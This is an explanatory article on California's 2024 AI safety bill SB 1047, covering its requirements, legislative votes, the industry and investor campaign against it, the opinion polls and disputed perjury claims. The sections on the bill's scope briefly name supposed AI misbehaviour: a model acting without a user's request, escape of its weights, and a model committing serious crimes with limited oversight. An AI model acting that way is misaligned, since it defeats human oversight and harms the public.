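# The 2024 industry campaign against California's AI safety bill, SB 1047

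## What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have required companies that train the largest artificial intelligence models to plan and test for catastrophes, such as the making of a biological weapon or a cyberattack on a power grid. The state's attorney general could have sued companies that failed to do so. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. Venture capital firms, technology companies and their trade associations fought it. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

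Legislators had amended SB 1047 eight times by July 3, 2024, and they amended it again, heavily, in August, so whether a claim about the bill is accurate can depend on the version. The July 3 version, reproduced in LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), was the current text while the campaign against the bill grew, so it is the fairest one for checking claims made that summer.

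### Which models it covered

Developers train an AI model by using huge amounts of data to adjust its numerical parameters, or "weights". Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. A model would have counted as a "covered model" only if its training compute exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The developer would have estimated that cost from the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, even if it used its own chips, and would not have counted salaries. From 2026, the $100 million threshold would have risen with inflation.

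No model known in mid-2024 was that large. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis prepared for a hearing on June 18, put the most advanced models at roughly a tenth of the compute threshold. The committee acknowledged that the threshold might become outdated, because smaller models could become dangerous as training data and designs improved, or models at 10^26 could turn out to be harmless. Its remedy was to let a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, reset the compute figure from 2027. Only the legislature could change the $100 million cost threshold, so if computing became cheap enough, a dangerous model could have fallen outside the law because it cost less than that to train.

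Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model to change what it does. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties for it. A model fine-tuned with fewer operations would have been a "covered model derivative", as would an unmodified copy or a copy combined with other software. The original developer's tests and safeguards had to take derivatives into account. This mattered most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Even the committee, which backed the bill, wrote that it was "not clear" a developer could guarantee a model's safety after so much further training by other people.

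The harms in view were extreme ones. The July text on LegiScan listed four kinds of "critical harm":

- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure for which a model gave precise instructions
- mass casualties, or damage on the same scale, from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it (one requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence)
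- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity

The bill did not count harm from information that people could already find elsewhere, or harm from a covered model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed. An earlier draft was narrower, counting only harm that would have been significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection objected that this draft might not cover a stabbing spree by a robot, because the robot's maker could just as easily have used a knife.

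SB 1047 defined many terms but not "mass casualties" or "unreasonable risk", and most of a developer's duties depended on the meaning of "unreasonable risk". Critics therefore had some basis for calling the bill vague, although courts routinely decide what is reasonable.

### What a developer had to do

Most of the bill's requirements would have applied before training. A developer first had to put in place cybersecurity protections appropriate to the risks, including attacks by sophisticated and well-funded groups, and then adopt a written "safety and security protocol". Under the text on LegiScan, following this protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model, or a derivative, posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Reasonable assurance, as the bill defined it, "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The protocol had to be specific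 enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it, and senior staff had to be in charge of it. The developer had to send a copy to the Frontier Model Division, review the protocol every year, and submit any revision within ten business days.

The bill would also have required the protocol to specify in advance the tests and the results needed to pass them. The protocol would have had to explain how the testing accounted for later changes to the model, including the removal of its safeguards, and for the possibility that someone would use the model to help build another covered model. It would also have had to describe the procedure in enough detail for third parties to repeat it.

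Once the model existed, and before using it or releasing it, the developer had to:

- assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or enabling a critical harm
- put reasonable safeguards in place
- make sure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace the model's actions back to it

If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not put the model to commercial or public use. The committee had tightened this provision, the bill's strictest, in June. Under the previous wording, developers had to "refrain from" releasing such a model, and the committee's analysts, after consulting a dictionary, worried that this only required a company to try its best.

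Until June, the bill also let developers avoid most of these duties. The digests of successive versions in CalMatters' *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) describe a "limited duty exemption", which a developer could claim before training if it could show that the model would not have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, since nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that the provision was confusing and removed it. The industry's complaint was sound, but the change made the bill stricter, because every developer of a covered model then had to carry out the full risk assessment.

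The bill would also have required the company's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify compliance to the Frontier Model Division each year under penalty of perjury, a condition that opponents criticized. The company would have had to submit a certification within 30 days of a model's first release as well. It would have described the critical harms the model might reasonably cause, assessed the risk that the protocol would not be enough to prevent them, and explained how the signing officer had verified compliance.

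Before training began, the developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run, the covered model, and every derivative the developer controlled. The press called this a kill switch, and the protocol had to state when the developer would use it.

The committee's June draft would have required a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before any release. The July 3 text was less strict and would have required an independent audit every year from January 1, 2028, ending in a signed report that listed any breaches and assessed the company's internal controls. The final bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), moved the first audits up to 2026, which made it stricter than the July text on timing.

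The bill would have required developers to report a safety incident to the Frontier Model Division within 72 hours of learning of it or of having enough facts to reasonably believe it had happened. Four kinds of event would have qualified if they demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm: a model acting without a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights, a critical failure of its controls, and unauthorized use to cause critical harm. The risk condition would have excluded ordinary malfunctions.

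Some duties fell on companies that only rented out computers. The bill reached any "computing cluster" with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster running flat out would reach the covered-model threshold in about eleven and a half days. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to:

- collect the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose
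- assess whether the customer meant to train such a model
- keep the records for seven years
- be able to shut down the resources involved

Cluster operators, and developers selling access to covered models, also had to publish uniform price schedules.

The burden these requirements would have imposed was disputed from the start. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called them "not onerous", because they applied only to models costing over $100 million and broadly matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow. The committee was recommending the bill, so it was not neutral, but the large developers had indeed promised safety testing at international summits in 2023 and 2024. Those promises were voluntary, and a company that broke one risked only some embarrassment. SB 1047 would have added the risk of a lawsuit.

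### Whistleblowers, public computing and enforcement

The committee opened its analysis with "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter in which current and former AI company employees argued that their employers had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. The bill addressed that concern by protecting whistleblowers. Under the July text on LegiScan, a developer could not stop employees from going to the attorney general or the state labor commissioner, or punish them for it, if they had reasonable cause to believe the company was breaking the safety rules. They were also protected if they reasonably believed a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small to be a covered model and the employer had broken no law. Contractors and some unpaid advisers had the same rights as staff. Companies also had to run an anonymous internal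 reporting channel and give the person who used it an update at least once a month.

CalCompute, the part of the bill meant to help smaller players, was to be a public cloud computing cluster for research into the safe use of large AI models. It would have been open to startups, academics and community groups that could not afford such computing themselves. California's Department of Technology would have commissioned consultants to plan it and could have accepted private donations for the project, but the bill set aside no money for it. In June, Wiener agreed to work on moving CalCompute into the state's university system.

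The attorney general would have enforced the bill, and the labor commissioner could have enforced some of the whistleblower rules. The bill listed nobody else who could bring a civil action for a violation, though an employee harmed by a breach of the whistleblower rules could ask a court for a temporary or preliminary injunction. For violations on or after January 1, 2026, the civil penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for a later one. For a model with $100 million in training computing costs, those limits would have been $10 million and $30 million.

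In the July version, a court could impose those penalties before anyone had come to harm. But it could order that a model be modified, shut down or deleted only if the model had caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The state could also recover damages, including punitive damages. Contract terms that shifted liability onto customers were void, and courts had to disregard corporate structures that a company had set up to avoid liability.

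### Who wanted the bill, and why it mattered outside California

Wiener wrote the bill, with Senators Roth, Rubio and Stern as coauthors. Three organizations sponsored it, meaning that they backed it from outside the legislature and helped steer it through: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a San Francisco research nonprofit; Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy; and Encode Justice, a youth-led group now called Encode. The best-known supporters were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and Elon Musk also backed it, as did Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, former OpenAI employees who had publicly criticized the company. Outside the field, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women, the *Los Angeles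 Times* editorial board and more than 120 Hollywood figures supported the bill.

SB 1047 attracted so much attention because Congress had passed nothing like it. President Biden had issued an executive order on AI in 2023, and Wiener drew on it heavily, but an executive order is less permanent than a statute. The bill would have applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it was based, and few developers of expensive models could afford to stay out of that market. ASIS's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* noted that many of the largest were based in the state anyway. California had already legislated on consumer privacy and net neutrality when Congress did not act. Opponents of the bill were therefore trying to stop something close to a national rule.

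### From introduction to veto

Hardly anyone in the legislature voted against SB 1047 before the end of August. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* and LegiScan's *Votes* together record seven votes from April 2 to July 2, with two noes in total. Those figures slightly understate the opposition, because legislators who dislike a measure often withhold their vote instead of voting no. According to Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024), all three Republicans on the Assembly privacy committee withheld their votes in June and voted no on the floor in August. Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat on the same committee, switched from yes to no.

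Published counts of the Assembly's final vote differ. Ghaffary (2024) reported 41 to 9 that evening, but the official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), lists 48 ayes and 16 noes by name. A bill needs 41 votes to pass the 80-seat Assembly, so the earlier count was probably taken before the last members voted.

The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. In August, it approved the Assembly's changes 30 to 9, according to the action history on BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. More senators voted no the second time, even though the August amendments had given opponents part of what they wanted. Newsom then had until September 30 to act on it and dozens of other AI bills, as the law firm Pillsbury noted at the time.

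| Date (2024) | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| February 7 | Wiener introduces the bill | |
| April 2 | A first Senate committee approves it | 9–0 |
| April 23 | A second Senate committee approves it | 11–0 |
| May 6 | Senate Appropriations Committee places it on the suspense file, a holding list for bills with a cost to the state | 7–0 |
| May 16 | Senate Appropriations Committee releases it with amendments | 5–0 |
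| May 21 | Senate passes it | 32–1 |
| June 18 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee approves it with amendments | 8–0 |
| July 2 | Assembly Judiciary Committee approves it with amendments, printed the next day | 9–1 |
| August 15 | Wiener accepts major amendments, which enter the printed text on August 19 | |
| August 28 | Assembly passes it | 48–16 |
| August 29 | Senate agrees to the Assembly's changes | 30–9 |
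| September 9 | The legislature presents it to the governor | |
| September 29 | Newsom vetoes it | |

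## Who opposed the bill and how they campaigned

Trade associations began writing to the legislature against SB 1047 within five weeks of its introduction. Venture capital firms joined the public opposition in June, after the Senate had passed the bill, and OpenAI came out against it a week before the Assembly's final vote. Most of the opponents would not have had to comply with the bill, but many had invested in companies that might have to, or represented businesses that used other companies' models.

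### Investors

Andreessen Horowitz, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm also known as a16z, was the loudest opponent. In an August 2 letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) said it had more than $35 billion in committed capital and that its funds held stakes in nearly 100 AI development firms. Several companies it funded had raised well over $100 million each to pay for training, so a few might soon have crossed the bill's cost threshold. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who was openly critical of the campaign, reported in The American Prospect that the firm had also invested in two bigger companies, OpenAI and Facebook (now Meta), and that its co-founder Marc Andreessen sat on Meta's board.

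Y Combinator is a San Francisco startup accelerator that gives young companies money and coaching in return for shares. Airbnb, Dropbox and DoorDash went through it. About half the companies it was supporting in 2024 worked on AI, according to Politico's *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento*. Its offices were in the district Wiener represented. Y Combinator campaigned in the name of "Little Tech", and most of the founders it spoke for ran small companies. But it also held a stake in OpenAI, as Lovely pointed out, and OpenAI was one of the few companies likely to train a covered model soon.

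The National Venture Capital Association, the investors' trade body, tried to show how much money was involved. Its August 6 letter counted more than 4,200 California AI startups that had raised $159 billion since 2020, including $31 billion in 2024 (NVCA, 2024). These figures measure the industry's size but are a poor guide to what the bill put at risk, because hardly any of those startups could have afforded a $100 million training run.

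### AI developers

Meta, Google and OpenAI were among the companies the bill was written for. Meta had a particular reason to worry because it gave away the weights of its Llama models. Users had downloaded them more than 300 million times, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. In June, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote to Wiener that the bill would discourage such releases. Google told lawmakers that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". Microsoft also sent a long letter. Google and Microsoft rent out computing power on a large scale, so the bill's rules for computing clusters would have applied to them as well as its rules for developers.

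The Markup noted that the big companies said almost nothing about the bill's whistleblower protections, and Google declined to discuss them when asked. Attacking these protections would have been awkward so soon after the "Right to Warn" letter. The companies focused on testing, liability and the danger to open-weight models.

Not all developers opposed the bill. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offered to support it if it was amended, and Elon Musk, who ran the AI company xAI, endorsed it two days before the Assembly vote.

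### Trade associations and smaller groups

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) organized the main business coalition. Eight associations signed the letter that CalChamber (2024) sent to the Senate Judiciary Committee on March 26. Three represented the technology industry: TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA). The others, besides CalChamber, represented manufacturers, advertisers, market researchers and businesses that want fewer lawsuits. The market researchers were customers of companies that might train a covered model and were not going to train one themselves. The coalition warned that the bill would hold back beneficial uses of AI along with harmful ones.

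Large companies could also oppose the bill through an association without signing anything themselves. Members of the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, included Meta, Amazon, Google, Apple and TikTok's owner ByteDance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*. Meta and Google therefore opposed SB 1047 both in their own names and through the Chamber.

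Several smaller organizations also campaigned against the bill. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta had launched in December 2023 to promote open AI development, complained that the bill contained technically infeasible requirements. Context Fund published an analysis of the bill that larger groups cited in a letter to Newsom. Alliance for the Future, a recently founded advocacy group, opposed regulation based on fears of AI catastrophe. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and the Foundation for American Innovation had no AI models of their own to protect, and their opposition was consistent with their general preference for light regulation.

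All these names appeared on the Chamber of Progress' campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. The page gave the arguments against the bill and a long list of opponents, which looked more varied than it was. All eight associations from the March letter had separate entries, some under "Industry Groups" and others under "Additional Organizations". The "Issue Experts" included machine learning researchers, but also a genomics researcher.

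### Who wanted changes and who wanted no bill

Organizations that lobby the California legislature usually declare a formal position on a bill. "Oppose" means that the organization is asking legislators to vote no. "Oppose unless amended" means that it would drop its opposition in return for changes, and "support if amended" means that it would support the bill in return for changes.

The CalChamber coalition opposed SB 1047 outright from March and still opposed it after the August amendments. On August 23, the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) told Assembly members that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill. On SB 53, the narrower bill that Wiener carried in 2025, CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet instead took an "oppose unless amended" position, according to that year's analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.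 The Chamber of Progress opposed both bills.

The positions of the two best-known investors, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, were harder to classify. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reported that Y Combinator's founders thanked legislators for earlier amendments before setting out their remaining concerns. Andreessen Horowitz wrote in August that people negotiating in good faith could still find the right solution. Wiener (2024) had told both firms in a July 1 public letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, that neither had sent him a detailed proposal, although he had first asked Y Combinator for comments in 2023.

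Andreessen Horowitz probably had no amendment to offer that Wiener could have accepted. In June, one of its partners had explained what the firm wanted from regulators: "There should be zero liability at the model layer." Midha (2024) argued in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* for punishing people who misuse AI and leaving model developers alone. SB 1047 would have lost most of its purpose if it had met this demand.

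Other opponents qualified their objections. The National Venture Capital Association objected to the bill "as currently written" and offered to work on it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which is separate from CalChamber, opposed it "as drafted". OpenAI, however, wrote "OPPOSE" at the top of its letter and proposed no changes, because it wanted Congress and federal agencies to regulate instead. Among the leading developers, only Anthropic sent Wiener a list of amendments and tied its support to them.

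### The quiet months, March to May

The first letters were ordinary lobbying. On March 11, O'Boyle, the Chamber of Progress's senior director for technology policy, wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee to oppose the bill but praised CalCompute, its plan for public computing (O'Boyle, 2024). Two weeks later, the CalChamber coalition wrote to the same committee and sent a copy to Governor Newsom's legislative office, half a year before he had to decide on the bill.

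The coalition's March letter already contained nearly every argument used against the bill that summer. The associations called the bill's standards vague and said it punished developers for other people's misuse. They warned that it would deter open-source releases, expose developers to criminal penalties, drive companies to other states and duplicate federal work. They also argued that the size threshold would burden large, responsible models while missing small, dangerous ones. The coalition's May 8 letter to the Senate Appropriations Committee, published by SIIA (2024), opened with almost the same paragraph as the March letter.

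If these letters changed votes, the record does not show it: the bill met almost no resistance in the Senate.

### Going public in June

The Senate's vote on May 21 alarmed people in the industry who had paid little attention to the bill until then. Politico described an explosion of online vitriol after the vote. In the week of June 17, the Chamber of Progress started an online petition.

Andreessen Horowitz appealed to its own audience of founders and engineers. On June 19 it published an edited version of a podcast interview with Anjney Midha, a general partner. The interview ended with a call for listeners to read the bill, since most people had not, and to post about it online, especially on Twitter, because legislators paid attention to posts there. Listeners in California were also asked to call their Assembly member and request a no vote in August.

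Midha said that founders and investors felt "blindsided" by the bill. Some no doubt did, but Wiener had published a detailed outline in September 2023, five months before introducing it. The firm's interviewer also said that a 1990s Apple Macintosh G4 would have been a national security threat under the bill's parameters. The interviewer confused a computer's speed with the total computing used to train a model. A G4 could do roughly a billion operations a second, so it would have needed about three billion years to reach the bill's threshold. The comparison comes from old export controls, which restricted computers by speed. The firm described those controls accurately in its August letter to Wiener.

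The Y Combinator letter came two days after the podcast transcript. Politico reported more than 140 founders had signed it, and The Markup reported more than 130. It was addressed to Assembly members Ash Kalra, chair of the Judiciary Committee, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Bauer-Kahan's committee had approved the bill three days earlier, so of the two committees, the founders could still influence only Kalra's, where just one member voted no.

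The founders raised fears about jail, open source and companies leaving the state, and said the bill's terms were so vague that judges could read them however they liked. They asked for a more "balanced approach" but suggested no wording for it. Luther Lowe, Y Combinator's head of public policy, called the letter "grassroots" and said it had "bubbled up" from founders in less than 48 hours. The founders may well have been eager to sign, but the letter came from an investor that owned part of their companies and had its own policy staff, so most people would not call it grassroots.

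Andreessen Horowitz published its own open letter in the last week of June, and Wiener answered both firms on July 1. He listed letters, podcasts, social media posts and a website among their statements, but didn't say which firm ran the website. He rejected several of their claims as false but wrote that he understood the worry about a fixed compute threshold. A few days later he told Fortune (2024), "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is," and compared the fight to the Jets and the Sharks in *West Side Story*.

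The two sides still talked. Wiener spoke at Y Combinator in July and said he would consider dropping the Frontier Model Division. He also heard objections from open-source developers at a town hall at GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code.

### The August letters

By August, opponents were writing to particular people at particular stages of the process. Andreessen Horowitz's letter of August 2 was a lawyerly, footnoted reply to Wiener. In it, the firm warned that the bill might be unconstitutional, a threat that had not been made on the podcast. Under the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine, courts can strike down a state law that burdens interstate trade far more than it benefits the state. The firm called the burdens of SB 1047 "tremendous" and its benefits to California close to zero. It relied on separate opinions by the justices in *National Pork Producers Council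 v. Ross*, a 2023 Supreme Court case about farm animals, which California had won.

The Chamber of Progress made a different constitutional argument on its campaign page. It said that computer code is a form of speech, so making developers certify a model in advance would be censorship before publication. Newsom vetoed the bill, so no court considered either argument. But legislators had reason to take the possibility of a lawsuit seriously, because NetChoice, another national technology association opposed to the bill, had already sued California over a 2022 law on children's online privacy.

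The National Venture Capital Association wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, on August 6, nine days before the committee decided whether to let the bill proceed. Because appropriations committees consider what a bill will cost the state, the association focused on California's finances. It wrote that the state had a budget deficit and depended heavily on capital gains taxes, so losing even a few AI startups could reduce its revenue.

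Much of the rest of its letter was out of date. The association attacked a requirement to rule out any "hazardous capability", which the Assembly privacy committee had removed in June. It described the Frontier Model Division as part of the Department of Technology, as in earlier drafts, and called the bill by its March title. Several passages closely follow the CalChamber coalition's March letter. Whoever wrote the association's letter evidently reworked the coalition's without checking the current bill, so it is weak evidence of what investors thought of the July text.

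CalChamber publicized the bill's prominent opponents. In an August 9 article, CalChamber (2024) told its members that a renowned computer scientist, a senior Democrat in Congress and academic researchers from nine universities or campuses had come out against the bill that week. These allies were useful to a business lobby because critics could not easily accuse them of simply protecting their profits.

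OpenAI relied on some of the same allies. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener on August 21, copying Newsom, the leader of the Senate and the members of the Assembly. OpenAI (2024) argued that weapons of mass destruction were a matter of national security, so federal agencies with the right experts should handle them, and that state offices would compete with those agencies for scarce staff. It quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren's warning that companies might leave California and noted that members of Congress had already asked Newsom to veto the bill. It suggested that states could deal with problems such as deepfakes and biased hiring software.

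Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was nearly right, since Kwon mentioned the safety protocols, the attorney general's role and the proposed Board of Frontier Models only to say that a state should not be in charge of them. He did not explain why any of these requirements would be unworkable. His letter was surprisingly general, given that OpenAI had talked with Wiener's staff for months.

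The final round of letters went mostly to the governor. On August 22, six days before the Assembly voted, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) urged him to veto the bill if it passed. Eight groups jointly asked him for a veto that month: the Bay Area Council, Chamber of Progress, Context Fund, Engine, NetChoice, the R Street Institute, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and TechFreedom. NetChoice's copy of their letter, *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), argued that developers would find it "difficult to impossible" to work out the average market price of computing, on which the $100 million threshold depended. In the R Street Institute's copy, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, the groups also regretted that legislators had reduced CalCompute to a feasibility study. The Chamber of Progress had praised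 CalCompute in March.

In September, opponents could sign *Open Letter*, a request for Newsom to veto the bill, through a form on a web page hosted on GitHub. The page's opening lines named no organization behind it. The page looked hastily made, with Wiener's name misspelled and the latest update dated September 2023, before the bill existed.

Lovely's *Lies and deception* accused the campaign of laundering false claims through respectable people. It traced the claims from Andreessen Horowitz's statements to academics and members of Congress, then to Nancy Pelosi, and finally to OpenAI, which cited the politicians. The later steps are easy to confirm, since OpenAI named Lofgren and Pelosi in its letter. The first is less certain, because trade associations had made most of the same arguments in March, before Andreessen Horowitz said anything publicly, and people who dislike a bill can reach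 the same objection independently.

### What the lobbying cost

Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying California's legislature, governor's office and state agencies between January and June 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times. That money covered SB 1047 and dozens of other policies. California requires organizations that employ lobbyists to report what they spend and which bills they lobby on, but not how much goes to each bill, so the share the two companies spent on SB 1047 is not publicly known.

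Dividing the total by the number of bills would not help either, because a company does not care equally about all of them. In the same months, for example, Google was fighting a proposal to make it pay news publishers. The $800,000 therefore overstates what Facebook and Google spent on SB 1047 through June 30, when the period ended. It also leaves out all spending by other opponents and everything the two companies spent later, although the main push by companies and investors came in August and September.

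Y Combinator lobbied formally in California for the first time, Lovely reported, and both it and Andreessen Horowitz hired lobbyists with ties to Newsom. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, described a "multi-million dollar campaign" against the bill but gave no figures. Her description may be true, but the lobbying reports cannot confirm it.

### The polls

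Both sides also paid for opinion polls, in which support for SB 1047 ranged from 28% to 80%. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), which the polling firm Bold Decision conducted for CalChamber, found that 46% of likely voters opposed the bill and 28% supported it. *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), from Economic Security Project Action, which backed the bill, surveyed voters nationwide, most of whom had no say in Californian politics.

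The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, ran four of the polls. It wrote one with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who had criticized the bill.

| Date (2024) | Sponsor | Respondents | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | Likely California voters | 77% | |
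| July 9 | AIPI | 1,000 Californians | 59% | 20% |
| Early August | AIPI | California voters | 65% | 25% |
| August 9–12 | CalChamber | 1,005 likely California voters | 28% | 46% |
| Late August | AIPI | Californians | 70% | |
| September 11–13 | Economic Security Project Action | 1,136 voters nationwide | 80% | |
| September 13–14 | AIPI with Dean Ball | 1,018 likely California voters | 62% | 25% |

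Economic Security Project Action also cited a Latino Community Foundation poll in which 75% of the state's Latino voters supported the bill.

CalChamber's poll result differed from the others because of how its questionnaire was worded. Before mentioning the bill, the pollster told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. The state had only about 18 million jobs in total. The pollster then asked whether they supported SB 1047, after telling them that it would create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed", that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars for ignoring "orders from state bureaucrats", and that "burdensome regulations" of this kind could drive companies and jobs away.

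The description did not mention safety testing, catastrophes or any argument for the bill. It also left out the $100 million threshold. Since fines were a percentage of training costs, only a company with enormous computing costs could have owed tens of millions, not what most people would call a small startup. A court would have imposed the fine, for breaking the law rather than for disobeying an official. Denise Davis of CalChamber told Lovely that the question came directly from the bill's language, which is hard to accept because that language includes the threshold. Wiener called it "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question" he had ever seen, and this time his anger was reasonable. Even with this wording, CalChamber could not get a majority against the bill.

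CalChamber gave the poll result to Politico's California newsletter just before the Assembly vote. According to Lovely, it did not publish the full questions until later that day, so the first people to see the result could not see how the pollster had obtained it.

AIPI's wording was much fairer, though it favored the bill in subtler ways. Its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), conducted in July, gave respondents arguments from both sides, including the opponents' warnings about red tape, small developers and companies leaving the state. But it first described the bill as a requirement for safety tests, with liability for developers "if their models cause catastrophic harm and they did not take appropriate precautions". Almost nobody would object to a bill described that way. The question did not mention the new state office or fines in cases where no harm had occurred.

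CalChamber's pollster led with the new agency the bill would create, the Frontier Model Division. AIPI's pollster left the agency out of the main question, which probably raised support for the bill in that poll. When AIPI asked about the bill's provisions one at a time, 74% supported safety measures for advanced AI, but only 53% overall and 36% of Republicans supported creating the division. The overall figure was the lowest for any provision.

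The July survey also suggests that many people did not hold strong opinions on the bill. While 59% supported it after reading about it, only 47% wanted their own representatives to vote for it, and 38% were unsure. Another 47% figure came from a question about the next election, where respondents said a representative's support for the bill would make no difference to their vote. Legislators could see from this that most people supported the bill but that ignoring them carried little electoral risk.

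AIPI also used its polls as campaign material. Its announcement of the July survey, *New Poll*, stressed that 64% of respondents who worked in the technology industry supported the bill. That group cannot have been large in a sample of 1,000 Californians, so the figure should have a wide margin of error. In early August, AIPI's *Poll* presented 65% support as a reason for legislators to reject the changes Anthropic requested. The rise from 59% to 65% could be due to chance, since the July survey alone had a margin of error of 5.2 points.

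The September poll with Ball is the best guide to public opinion because a critic of the bill helped write the questions. Respondents read that the bill would require safety protocols, audits and certificates of compliance, create a state board, and allow the attorney general to sue. They also read that opponents feared it would concentrate power in a few companies and harm open-source AI, and that supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it, with majority support among Democrats, independents and Republicans.

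The gap narrowed as the pollsters presented more of the opponents' case. When respondents chose between fuller arguments, 54% sided with supporters and 28% with opponents. When they saw lists of well-known people and groups on each side, including Musk for the bill and Pelosi against it, the split was 48% to 33%. The campaign's messengers may have mattered more to these voters than its arguments did, although the bill's supporters stayed ahead on every question.

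Wording also affected who people thought should regulate AI. When CalChamber's pollster asked whether AI policy was best addressed at the federal or state level, respondents chose the federal level by 51% to 25%. In the poll with Ball, the question mentioned that Congress might not act, and 47% wanted California to take the lead, while 34% wanted to leave it to the federal government.

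## The claim that developers could go to jail

Until August 2024, SB 1047 could have sent someone to prison, but only for lying to the state of California. Opponents often described a much wider danger. In their June letter, Y Combinator and its founders wrote that people who make AI software "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse" of it, which no version of the bill would have allowed. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* quotes the letter.

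### The clause and the claims

The founders were objecting to the certificates of compliance that developers would have had to submit to the Frontier Model Division under penalty of perjury. Under the July 3 text on LegiScan, a company would have had to swear in its yearly certificate that it had met its safety duties. The certificate would also have had to give the company's judgment of which critical harms the model "may reasonably cause or enable" and of the risk that its safety protocol would not prevent them.

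The clause did not make it a crime for those judgments to turn out wrong. The founders also called the penalty a "standard of product liability", which confuses two areas of law. Product liability makes a company pay for the harm its product does, while perjury law punishes people for lying in a sworn statement, whether or not harm follows.

The word "developer" added to the confusion. Many founders would call themselves developers, but the bill used the word for whoever trained a covered model, which in practice meant a very well-funded company. Only a senior officer of that company would have signed the yearly certificate. Its programmers, and founders building apps on someone else's model, would not have had to sign one.

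Andreessen Horowitz published three versions of the claim on one page. In its introduction to the June 19 interview with Midha, the firm wrote that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new agency "could land a developer in jail for perjury". That was close to the truth if the misrepresentation was deliberate. The interviewer then told listeners that model developers would face civil "and in some cases criminal liability", which was literally true but left out what the crime was. Midha wrongly replied as though the bill imposed criminal liability "when downstream users do something bad", and warned that no rational founder would "risk jail time or financial ruin" to advance AI.

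The Chamber of Progress went further, writing on its campaign page that developers would have to imagine every bad outcome of anyone using their tool, an impossible task that, "if not met, could result in being charged with perjury". The claim relied on the sworn statement about "hazardous capability" that the Assembly privacy committee had removed in June. The association was right that perjury can carry up to four years in prison.

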